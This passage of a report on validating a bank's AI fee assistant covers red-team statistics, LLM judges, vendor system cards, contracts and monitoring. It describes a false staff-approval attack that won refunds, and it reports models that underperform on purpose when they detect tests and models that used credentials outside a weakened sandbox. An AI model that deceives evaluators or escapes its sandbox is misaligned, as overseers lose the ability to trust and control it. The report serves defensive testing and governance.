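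Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared two defences that resemble these options, although both checked an action just before the agent carried it out. Fixed software rules reduced the average failure rate by 8 percentage points, and a second language model, which read the conversation and the policy, reduced it by 9. The software rules raised the combined score for resisting attacks and serving honest customers by almost 9 points on average, with gains for all six models tested. The second language model raised that score by only 2 points on average, and the score fell for two of the models tested. With either defence, the agents still failed in about 30% of attacks, so a developer should not assume that adding a check has solved the problem.

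The team begins the retest by rerunning the attack that worked and the other 19 attempts in its family. Someone who did not write the fix then writes ten new versions of the attack, because the developer may have tailored the fix to the wording in the log. The team also reruns the matching legitimate tasks, including one with a customer whose approval is on record.

Gehrmann and colleagues argue that red-team data should then become a fixed set of tests, which a bank can use to check its guardrails and see whether an old fault has returned. Software developers call this a regression set. For the fee assistant, it would contain every attack that worked, a few failed attempts from each attack family and all the honest tasks. It takes a few hours to run, so the bank can repeat it after each change to the prompt without assembling a red team.

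A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Gehrmann and colleagues regard fixed tests and red-teaming as complementary. Red-teamers look for new weaknesses, and the attacks that expose them go into the set. The bank should also add attacks from real incidents and, as with the validation questions, hide part of the set from the developers.

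## From red-team results to a release decision

In its first formal run of 600 attempts, the red team gets three unearned refunds from the fee assistant and produces no other forbidden outcome. All three come from one attack family, in which the customer falsely claims that an employee approved the payment. Whether that result is good enough depends on limits the bank should have written down before the run.

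### Setting the limits before the test

Like a lender under the EU AI Act, the bank fixes its limits in advance so that no one can choose them to fit the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers preregister their harm categories, the rates they want to detect and their decision criteria, as medical researchers do for drug trials.

The bank also needs a rule about repeat runs. If the true attack success rate is 1%, a run of 299 independent attempts has a 5% chance of finding no successful attack. If developers make ten changes that don't lower that rate and repeat the run after each one, they have a 40% chance of getting at least one clean run. The approval file should therefore include every run, and the plan should state how many runs the team may make before the project goes back to development.

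Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on two expected costs, and release makes sense when the expected cost of releasing an unsafe system is no higher than that of delaying a safe one. If an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the bank initially considers the two cases equally likely, the tests must bring the odds that the system is unsafe down to 1 to 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% attack success rate and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 attempts without a successful attack. If "unsafe" means 0.1%, and "safe" is again half that, it takes 9,204.

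The invented bank uses a simpler calculation for refunds. It assumes that fraudsters could make 5,000 attempts before anyone reacted. At a 1% success rate they would win 50 refunds, or $2,500, which the bank is willing to lose. It sets these limits:

- Customer data: a single disclosure from another customer's account stops the launch.
- Refunds: any family that wins an unearned refund goes back to the developers for a fix.
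- Overall rate: the upper 95% bound on the success rate, allowing for similar attempts within a family, must be below 1%.
- Honest tasks: the assistant must complete at least 90% of them.

### Why one average is a poor guide

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. Three refunds in 600 attempts is 0.5%, which is below a 1% limit, but all three came from one family of 20 attempts, where the rate is 15%. Three successes scattered at random among the 600 attempts would all land in the same family about one time in 1,000, so the assistant almost certainly has a specific weakness to the story that family uses.

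A fraudster who discovers the story has no reason to try the other 29 families. If he and his friends repeat it 5,000 times, a 15% success rate gives them 750 refunds of $50, or $37,500. At the 0.5% average rate, the loss would be only $1,250. The family's rate is uncertain because it was tested only 20 times. Its 95% interval is 5% to 36%, which corresponds to a loss of about $13,000 to $90,000. The $5,000 daily limit on refunds would spread the $37,500 over at least eight days, which gives staff time to notice.

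The overall success rate also depends on what else the testers tried. Only 240 of the 600 attempts were aimed at refunds, and 1.25% of those succeeded. If the team had added 400 requests for weapons instructions and the assistant had refused them all, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.3% even though the weakness remained. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), which uses a banking chatbot as an example, proposes separate scores for attempts that fit the application and attempts that don't. It also warns that a success rate applies only to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it.

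The choice of attacker can matter just as much. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how faithful models are to their sources, reports that attacks on one Llama 3.1 model succeeded between 1.7% and 13.0% of the time, depending on which model wrote them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a defined quantity only if the tester has specified the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and what counts as success. They say many published comparisons are like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. When they raised the model's randomness in a test with 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but individual prompts' chances of success became much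 more varied. A bank that tracked only the average would have missed that change.

The team also needs to take care over which attempts it counts when calculating a success rate. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do with their tools, reports technical failures as a separate rate and does not pool success rates from different benchmarks. If the payment software times out during 40 attempts, the team should repeat those attempts rather than count them as attacks the assistant resisted.

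### What a clean run supports

The developers fix the weakness in the payment software, which now checks for a recorded approval. The red team then writes new attempts in all 30 families and does a second run of 600. This run produces no forbidden outcomes, and the assistant completes 94% of the honest tasks.

The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

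p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A claim of "below 1%" requires 299 clean attempts, and a claim of "below 0.1%" requires 2,995. With 600 clean attempts, the bound is 0.5%.

The 95% describes the method rather than this particular assistant. If the true rate were 0.5% or more, a clean run of 600 would happen at most 5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would happen 55% of the time, so a clean run does little to rule out rarer weaknesses.

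All this assumes that the attempts are independent, but the 20 in a family tend to fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 attempts per family and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 600 attempts then provide about as much information as 125 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 2.4%, which is above the 1% limit. The bank would need about 1,435 attempts, or 72 families of 20, to meet the limit.

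The correlation is the least certain number in this calculation. The first run suggests a value near 0.1, but three successes are too few to estimate it well, so the bank uses a more cautious figure. Kaur also warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that lets the success rate vary between families. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.3% at the same correlation and would require about 40 families. The assistant fails to meet the limit under either calculation, but by much less under the beta-binomial.

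Spreading the attempts over more ideas is more efficient than adding attempts to each. With 108 families of five attempts each, the bank could meet the limit with 540 attempts, fewer than it made in either run. But five attempts would catch a weakness like the false approval story only 56% of the time, compared with 96% for 20. The testers may also run out of ideas and reuse old ones under new names.

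Repeating the same attempts does not enlarge the sample much either. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older model, in which Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one a customer would experience. The fee assistant's testers should state whether their results count prompts or responses.

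Kaur would also have developers report each kind of harm separately. For the second run, this makes the evidence look much thinner:

| Forbidden outcome | Families | Attempts | Bound if independent | Bound with correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned refund | 12 | 240 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Another customer's data | 8 | 160 | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| False fee statement | 6 | 120 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
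| Unlawful advice | 4 | 80 | 3.7% | 16.5% |
| All | 30 | 600 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Before the full run, the team retested the repaired weakness with the 20 original attacks from that family and ten new versions, and all 30 attacks failed. Even if the attempts are independent, that result supports only the claim that the attack success rate is below 9.5%. The change to the payment software, which an engineer can inspect, is better evidence that the weakness is gone.

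### Persistent attackers and imperfect judges

A success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. After 1,000 tries it is over 99%. The bank can lower these odds without changing the language model. If it blocks a customer from requesting refunds in the chat after five refusals, the chance per customer drops to about 2.5%, although someone with 20 accounts still gets 100 tries.

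The payment record shows whether a refund went out, but someone has to read a reply to decide whether it contains forbidden advice. Automated scorers can be badly wrong about this. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple scorers supplied with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the replies such a scorer flags will be real successes.

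A language model used as a judge can do better, and the bank can correct its count. The correction uses two figures that the bank measures on replies people have already marked. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, which are real successes that the judge catches and harmless replies that it flags by mistake:

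observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flagged 3% of 1,000 replies from an early prototype of the assistant for unlawful advice. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. About 10 of the 30 flags were correct, and the judge missed about three other replies that contained unlawful advice.

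The correction is fragile when successes are rare. If the judge's specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 2.5%. The bank would have to mark about 750 harmless replies by hand to know the specificity to within one percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors grow as the formula's denominator shrinks, as it does with a weak judge. The paper also warns against using one set of marked replies to correct the scores of different systems, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Rewriting the assistant's prompt could cause the same problem.

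People still need to read every reply the judge flags, but this does not recover the successful attacks it misses. If the judge catches only 80% of successful attacks, a run of 600 independent attempts with no flags supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the attack success rate, rather than 0.5%.

### What no sample can show

The calculations so far cover only the attacks the testers thought of, but fraudsters will study the assistant's refusals and try something else. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compared methods of attacking models that interpret images. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, success rates ranged from 9% with an existing method to 70% with one that adapted to the model's responses. These figures do not carry over to the fee assistant, which reads only text, but a bank that had tested Sonnet 4.6 with only the weaker method would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

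Adaptive testing by people helps, but the bank has to count it differently. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each on the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the messages are not independent. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how good the expert is at finding weaknesses that exist. Suppose such testers succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If their success rate against acceptable systems is 85% instead, perhaps because they define harm too broadly, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third.

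Few organisations measure this. The fee assistant's first version would be a convenient test because it has a known weakness. The bank could give it to testers who have not seen the log and count how many find the false approval story. If only two out of ten do, the group's failure to break the new version is weak evidence that it is safe.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect, which makes a clean result weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. More attempts of the same kind would not solve this, because they would all measure how the model behaves when it is tested. Some of the bank's precautions could reveal the test, such as giving dummy accounts unusual surnames so that leaks are easy to spot. Testers can make these accounts look more ordinary and compare the assistant's behaviour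 in tests with its behaviour in the pilot, but they can't rule the problem out.

### The decision on the fee assistant

The assistant meets three of the bank's four limits. It disclosed no customer data, no attack family obtained a refund in the second run, and it completed enough honest tasks. It fails the fourth because the upper bound on the overall attack success rate is 2.4%, above the limit of 1%.

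The bank could test another 42 families or revoke the assistant's access to the payment software, which is what makes a successful attack profitable. It chooses to revoke access and releases the assistant on condition that a person approves every refund. The assistant can still fill in refund requests, but no prompt can make it issue a payment. The executive can reconsider automatic refunds once the red team has tested 72 families without a successful attack.

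This changes the system that the red team tested. Text written by a customer now reaches an employee through the request form, and someone could use it to mislead her. The team therefore runs a short extra test of the form before the pilot starts.

### Making the approval real

If 5% of conversations lead to a refund request, the reviewer will receive 2,000 requests a month, or about 95 per working day, which will take nearly five hours a day to review. The bank therefore needs one person with most of her day free, and a trained colleague to cover absences and help on the day after monthly fees are charged, when requests may double. National Law Review reports the OCC's view that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight.

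The information the reviewer sees matters as much as the time she has. If the form shows only the assistant's summary, such as "customer has staff approval for refund", the false claim that misled the assistant will probably mislead her too. The form should show the fee, the rule that applies and any approval in the bank's own records, and mark the customer's explanation as unverified.

Suppose she then rejects 90% of unearned requests. If attackers found another story that worked on the assistant 15% of the time and tried it 5,000 times, her review would cut the loss from $37,500 to $3,750. But the attack would also add 750 requests to her queue, about eight days' work, and she would be under pressure to hurry. Steptoe suggests that effective oversight of autonomous systems may require the ability to suspend activity promptly. The bank could have the software stop accepting refund requests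 when more than 200 arrive in a day, until a manager has looked at them.

The pilot covers 5% of customers and will produce about five requests a day, too few to show whether the reviewer can keep up after full release. Before that release, the bank should give her a rehearsal day with 95 requests, 20 of which she should reject. If she rejects 18 of those 20, her measured detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. The test requests that the bank plants each month after launch will narrow that range.

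It should also record each decision, the reason for it and the time it took. Crowell & Moring notes that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective.

### When one success is enough to refuse

The bank can tolerate some risk of unearned refunds because it has capped the loss, but it cannot undo a disclosure of customer data. Gehrmann and colleagues describe risk as a combination of probability and severity. They note that data privacy and breach notification laws, which often set tight deadlines, govern the client information that financial firms hold.

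Statistics are of limited help with this kind of harm. By Kaur's figures, the bank would need about 30,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to show that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the second run included 160. Even at that rate, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of seeing another customer's data.

The case for letting the assistant read accounts therefore depends on how the bank built it. Each chat receives an access key that opens only the logged-in customer's account, so the assistant cannot request another. An engineer can check this in the code, and the red team's 160 failed attempts are consistent with it.

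A single disclosure would show that this argument is wrong somewhere, however rarely the attacks succeed. If a faulty setting caused the disclosure, the bank can return the project to the developers and test again. If the assistant cannot do its job without access to every customer's records, one disclosure may be reason to reject it altogether.

### Numerical limits or argued judgement

The refund case is one argument for numerical limits. An executive who saw "no successes in 600 attempts" would probably have approved automatic payments if the limit had not prevented it. An auditor can also check a number more easily than an argument. Without such limits, reporting may be less exact. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

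One argument for judgement is that the 2.4% bound applies only to the mixture of attempts the testers chose. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mixture places no limit on the rate in another unless something links the two. The bank also assumed the correlation, and its testers decided what counted as a separate family. A team under pressure could split each family into three, report 90 families and pass without devising any new attacks. For rare, severe harms, no feasible number of attempts would be enough, so someone has to judge the design.

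One weakness of relying on judgement is that a capable manager can argue plausibly for almost any result once she has seen it. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring the argument, and the finding that would disprove it, to be written down before the test. For account access, the argument would be that a key opens only one account, and any detail from another account would disprove it.

A sensible rule is to block any release that misses a limit. If a release meets the limits, the executive would still have to explain in writing, before approving it, why she expects the assistant to withstand attacks that nobody tried.

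## Bought-in models and changes after release

The fee assistant has passed its release gates, but the bank controls only part of it. The vendor can change or withdraw the language model, and the bank's staff will want to edit the prompt, the documents and the permissions. After any of these changes, the approval file may describe a system that customers no longer use.

### What a system card shows

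Much of the public evidence about a vendor's model comes from its system card, a report in which the developer describes the tests it ran before release. If the fee assistant runs on Claude Opus 5.5, the relevant card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers dangerous capabilities, harmful requests, bias and behaviour as an agent.

The prompt-injection results are the most useful to the bank. On every such test in the card, Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better. But Anthropic warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. When tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

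Anthropic ran the agent tests in coding and computer-control settings, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so it tested neither the service the bank buys nor the assistant the bank has built. The results still suggest that the bank should not rely on the model to refuse a dishonest refund request, which is another reason to enforce the refund rules in the payment software.

| Test in the card | Result for Opus 5.5 | Use to the bank |
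|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 | Helps in choosing a version; the bank must still attack its own prompt, documents and tools |
| Malicious requests to an agent | Lowest refusal rate of the models compared | A warning to enforce limits in software |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rare | Encouraging, but the bank needs its own honest tasks, such as an angry customer who is owed $35 |
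| Bias and political balance | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 | Does not show whether customers who write second-language English get worse answers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could help with known weapons, but not novel ones | Almost none |

None of these tests measures how often the assistant misquotes the bank's fees, because the developer does not have the fee schedule.

The bank should also ask which version each result describes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card by the blogger thezvi, notes that the outside evaluator METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. The review also criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what score would have crossed its threshold for biological risk. A bank can avoid that criticism by setting its limits before testing.

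A model's card is harder to rely on when the model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Independent tests can help a bank draw up a shortlist. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tried 15 indirect prompt-injection attacks on many models. The chance of a successful attack ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that wide is a good reason to keep a model away from payment references that strangers can write. But the bank can't use the 2.3% as an estimate for the fee assistant,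 which has different tools and reads different text.

### Who answers for the vendor's model

For conventional models, the Federal Reserve and its partners accept in SR 26-2 that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but say that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product and understand its design, development data and performance. It should then monitor whether the product remains accurate and fit for purpose. The bank should document and justify any customisation and evaluate it as part of validation.

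SR 26-2 excludes the fee assistant's language model, but its advice on customisation suits the model well. The prompt, document search and refund rules are the bank's own adjustments, and validators can examine every line of them.

Greenberg Traurig reports that in the OCC's view, set out in a November framework that sets no expectations for banks, outsourcing development or hosting does not generally shift accountability away from the bank. That includes AI from a fourth party, a supplier to the bank's supplier. For example, the bank might license its chat software from a firm that rents a language model from someone else. If the model's developer replaces it and the software firm doesn't warn the bank, the bank is still accountable when the software quotes the wrong fees.

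The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper on third-party risk management (TPRM), asks the federal agencies to clarify that banks need not directly manage "Nth-parties", the suppliers further down the chain. That seems fair, since a bank with hundreds of vendors cannot audit all their subcontractors. The bank can still require each vendor to name the model inside its product and pass on notices about that model.

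A vendor can also add a function without changing the model. If the chat software gains a memory that carries details between conversations, the assistant on a shared family computer might mention a wife's overdraft to her husband. Steptoe's list of risks that conventional controls may miss includes vendor systems whose capabilities change without adequate visibility.

The rules on vendors may change soon. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on third-party risk management, dated 11 September. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) still described the revision as a proposal in late November.

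### Contract terms that make a gate possible

A conventional service agreement covers matters such as system availability. National Law Review reports that the OCC thinks such agreements may be inadequate for AI, and encourages banks to consider whether they get advance notice of material changes and have enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a vendor's system. The following terms would suit the fee assistant. The time periods are illustrative.

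| Term | What the bank asks for | Why the gate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 60 days' warning of a new model, filter or function, including those from the vendor's suppliers | Time to retest |
| Fixed version | The tested version stays available and unchanged until the retest ends | Test results that describe what customers use |
| Permission to red-team | Written consent to attack the service, with a contact in case of trouble | Without it, the vendor may treat the exercise as abuse and close the account |
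| Incident notice | A call within 24 hours if a fault or breach could affect the bank | The bank can restrict the assistant before it has a full explanation |
| Logs | Prompts, replies, tool calls and version numbers, in a form the bank can keep | Staff can find the customers whom an error affected |
| Exit | A right to suspend use at once, recover data and leave after an unacceptable change | The bank can afford to refuse a new version |

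The vendor's notice period for withdrawing a model version has to be at least as long as a full retest of the replacement. If the retest takes six weeks and the vendor withdraws the old version after 30 days, the bank must spend 12 days either without the assistant or with an untested version.

The term "version" should cover the vendor's filters as well as its model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and says that Fable's filters block some benign requests. Help Net Security reported that early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1. A filter change of that size could alter how many honest customers an assistant turns away, even if the model stayed the same.

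National Law Review also suggests an AI addendum to the contract with limits on using customer data for training, a duty to cooperate with investigations and an allocation of liability. Mayer Brown suggests that the parties may agree to reserve remedies for material breaches of a system's limits but still require the vendor to report actions outside the system's authority. Under such terms, if the assistant read an account field it should not have but showed it to no one, the bank would get no compensation but would learn of the weakness.

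Transparency is the contract term that banks most clearly struggle to get. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that US regulators proposed closer oversight of the firms behind banks' core systems because these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. They are not AI developers, so this is only indirect evidence about language model contracts. There is even less evidence on how often AI vendors agree to fixed versions or red-teaming.

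If a bank cannot get a contract term from a vendor, it can limit what the assistant is allowed to do. For example, if the vendor will not keep the model version fixed, the bank could deny the assistant access to accounts and have software insert every fee from the bank's own table. The vendor could still change the assistant's tone or explanations without warning, but not the fees it quotes.

### Which changes reopen the gate

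After any change, the bank asks which of its test results might no longer hold and whether the change could cause more harm than the executive accepted at release. The first answer determines how much to retest:

- Full retest: the change could affect behaviour anywhere in the system, or nobody can tell where. The bank repeats validation and runs new attacks in every family.
- Partial retest: the change affects a part that the bank can identify. The bank tests that part and replays the regression set, the red team's saved attacks and honest tasks.
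- No retest: the change cannot affect what the assistant reads, writes or does. A new colour for the chat window would qualify. Someone records the reason.

If the possible harm has grown, the decision goes back to the executive, even if the retest is small. Someone outside the development team classifies each change, and uncertain cases get the more demanding test.

| Change | Example | Usual response |
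|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the language model | Full retest |
| Prompt | A rewritten instruction about refunds | Partial retest |
| Documents | A new fee schedule | Questions on the changed fees, and a check that the old schedule has gone |
| Tool | The assistant can now send emails | Full red-team run; validation of the new task |
| Permission | A higher refund limit | Partial retest; the executive decides again |
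| Customer group | Small businesses gain access | New test questions and attacks based on their accounts |
| Volume | Conversations rise from 40,000 to 200,000 a month | A test of staff capacity and limits |
| Published attack | A new way to hide instructions in a payment reference | The red team tries it within days |

Volume belongs in the table even though a change in volume leaves the software the same. At 200,000 conversations a month, the employee who approves refunds would receive about 475 requests per working day, which would take about 24 hours to review at three minutes each. For new customer groups, the Federal Reserve and its partners give similar advice on conventional models. They say that when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls.

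If a product manager changes one sentence of the prompt each week, no single edit looks important, but after six months little of the tested prompt may remain. The bank should therefore compare each edit with the last fully tested version instead of last week's, and do a full retest at least once a year. It can also agree in advance on the tests for predictable changes, much as US rules allow for planned changes to medical devices.

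### When the vendor replaces the model

A new model needs a full retest even if the vendor describes it as an improvement, because versions can differ greatly. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were supposed to stay inside. Most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell with each version, but a bank would want to know before launch about a similar-sized rise.

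The bank runs the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version got six of 400 fee questions wrong and the new one gets five wrong. The total is slightly better, but if the old version answered four of those five correctly, the errors have moved to topics nobody is monitoring. Validators also need to recheck any language model they use as a judge, since they measured its mistakes on the old version's replies.

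The red team then tries new attacks in all 30 families, because the saved attacks may reflect weaknesses specific to the old model. If the new version passes, 5% of customers get it first while the others stay on the old one. This requires the vendor to keep both versions available.

### When the refund limit rises to $500

Suppose the model stays the same, but the customer service department wants to raise the refund limit from $50 to $500. An employee still approves every payment. The accuracy results for ordinary fee questions still hold, so the bank needs to retest only the 12 refund families and the employee's ability to spot bad requests. The executive has to decide again because the possible loss has grown tenfold.

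The existing evidence does not support the higher limit. In the last run, all 240 attempts at an unearned refund failed, which gave an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate after allowing for similarities among the attempts. If fraudsters made 5,000 attempts, up to 290 false requests could get past the assistant. An employee who rejects 90% of them would approve up to 29. The bank was willing to lose $2,500, but it could lose up to $14,500 if each refund were $500, compared with $1,450 at $50 each.

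A second employee who independently rejected 90% of the remaining requests would bring the expected loss back to $1,450. But two people who read the same misleading form will tend to miss the same frauds, so the second should work from the fee records and not see the first one's decision. Alternatively, the bank could send any claim above $50 to the call centre and leave the assistant's limit unchanged. That seems the better choice if large refunds are rare.

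The $5,000 daily cap on refunds would allow only ten payments of $500, so the department will probably ask to raise the cap next. If it also rises tenfold, a fraud that goes unnoticed for two days could cost $100,000 instead of $10,000. The executive should consider both requests together.

### Monitoring as a continuing test

According to National Law Review, the OCC points out that an AI system can take harmful actions while technically running normally. An ordinary alarm goes off only when a system stops working, so monitoring also has to examine the AI system's replies and payments.

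Reviewers can look for common errors by reading a random sample of 400 conversations each month. At a normal error rate of 1.5%, they would expect to find about six errors. If the bank investigated whenever they found 11 or more, it would have a false alarm in about one month in 24. If the true rate doubled to 3%, the chance of triggering an investigation would be about 65% in the first month and 88% within two months. By then, customers would have received more than a thousand additional wrong answers, so the bank should also act on complaints and replay its tests more often than monthly.

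Sampling will usually miss rare, severe events. If ten of 40,000 conversations revealed another customer's data, a sample of 400 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Software needs to check every reply for another customer's account details, and a single match should raise an alarm.

Rerunning the regression set each night can reveal changes that the vendor did not announce. Some results will vary by chance, so the bank first measures how much they vary when the version is unchanged. If three to seven of the 300 tests normally fail and 18 fail one night, the bank should ask the vendor whether the model has changed.

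Aldridge and Krawciw apply a related mathematical method to this idea for trading systems. They track the covariance between costs and a system's decisions, which shows how strongly the decisions depend on cost information, and compare it with its value at validation. Their monitor becomes exact if the firm can replay cases through the decision-making part of the system, even without the model's weights. They tested it only on synthetic data, but the point about replay is useful to a bank that cannot inspect its vendor's model.

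The bank sets its triggers for suspension in advance:

| Event | First action |
|---|---|
| A reply contains another customer's data | Switch off the whole assistant |
| Refund requests exceed 200 in a day | Stop accepting requests until a manager has looked at them |
| An old attack works again | Stop refund requests; go back to the previous version |
| The vendor changes the version without notice | Remove account access until the bank has retested |
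| Reviewers find 11 or more errors in 400 conversations | Read more conversations; send the affected topic to staff |

Someone on duty can take each of these actions without waiting for a meeting. To turn the assistant back on, the bank needs a retest result and a named approver. Otherwise, the person with the most to gain from a quick restart may make the decision.

### When a model is withdrawn or suspended

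Vendors release new models quickly. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and Help Net Security reported the arrival of Fable 5.2 on 10 November, ten weeks later. A bank that fully retested every release at that pace would spend six of every ten weeks testing. It could reasonably skip some releases if its contract keeps the tested version available after newer ones come out.

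A vendor can also substitute a different model for a single reply. When Fable blocks a high-risk request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8 if the request concerns cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it concerns biology. A bank that uses such a service might never have tested the substitute model, so it should find out whether a false alarm could trigger the switch, for example when a customer describes how someone broke into her account.

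A vendor may suspend the assistant's model without advance notice after a security incident. The bank therefore needs a fallback that staff can start within minutes, such as a page of fixed answers about common fees and extra people in the call centre. A language model from another vendor can serve as a fallback only if it has passed the same gates. Given Gray Swan's results, the bank cannot safely assume that two models resist hidden instructions equally well.

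The bank also needs its own way to shut off a vendor's model, in case the vendor leaves a faulty one running. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports the law firm Polsinelli's advice that banks test whether they can suspend an agent, revoke its access and preserve its prompts and activity logs. Such a test can show whether staff have the access and authority to contain an agent without interrupting the underlying banking service. For example, the employee on duty might find that she can close the chat window but cannot revoke the agent's access to accounts.

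A bank needs logs to find and repay affected customers. Suppose a faulty update told customers for nine days that international transfers were free. The bank searches every conversation from those days and finds 310 customers who received the false answer, 95 of whom then made one transfer each and paid a $45 fee. It repays them $4,275 without waiting for complaints and gives the other 215 the correct answer. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the bank discovers the fault on day 45, the bank can do this only if it kept its own copy. Crowell & Moring adds that activity records may be needed to assess whether an agent stayed within its authority.

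### Should continuous testing replace the gate?

Because models change every few weeks, a single approval is arguably out of date almost as soon as someone signs it. Aldridge and Krawciw's criticism of static validation supports this argument. On this view, the bank should release small changes often, test them continuously and reverse them when something goes wrong.

A slow release gate can also keep customers on a less safe version. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5's improved resistance to prompt injection. If a bank takes six weeks to approve an update like that, its assistant stays more exposed to these attacks during that time. An urgent security fix should therefore get a fast partial retest, followed by a full one, and the bank can switch off refund requests in the meantime.

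The bank may find a leak too late to undo it, which is also the objection to Breeden's case for making monitoring the main control. Relying on monitoring alone also requires monitoring that works. In an informal LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of finance professionals reported having no operational governance framework for agentic AI. The respondents chose themselves, so the figure may be too high, but it gives little reason to think that most firms are ready to drop their release gates.

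Testing before release can also miss a rare leak, so the gate protects account data mainly by having the engineer check the access keys.

The case for replacing the fee assistant's gate is strongest where mistakes are easy to reverse. The bank could let the customer service team improve explanations every week under automated tests and sampled review. A new tool, a larger payment or access to more data should still require a named person's approval first, because a fault there could cause harm the bank cannot undo.

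## Release decisions in health care and medicines

The invented bank can release its fee assistant without asking a supervisor. A company that sells AI for diagnosing or treating patients often needs authorisation first from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. The hospital that buys the product then decides whether to use it. For much other medical software, such as tools that write up doctors' notes, the hospital's decision is the only one.

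### When medical AI counts as a device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever technology it uses. For most moderate- or high-risk devices, the maker must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or supply fuller evidence that it is safe and effective. A company that sells a device without a required authorisation breaks the law, unlike a bank that departs from SR 26-2.

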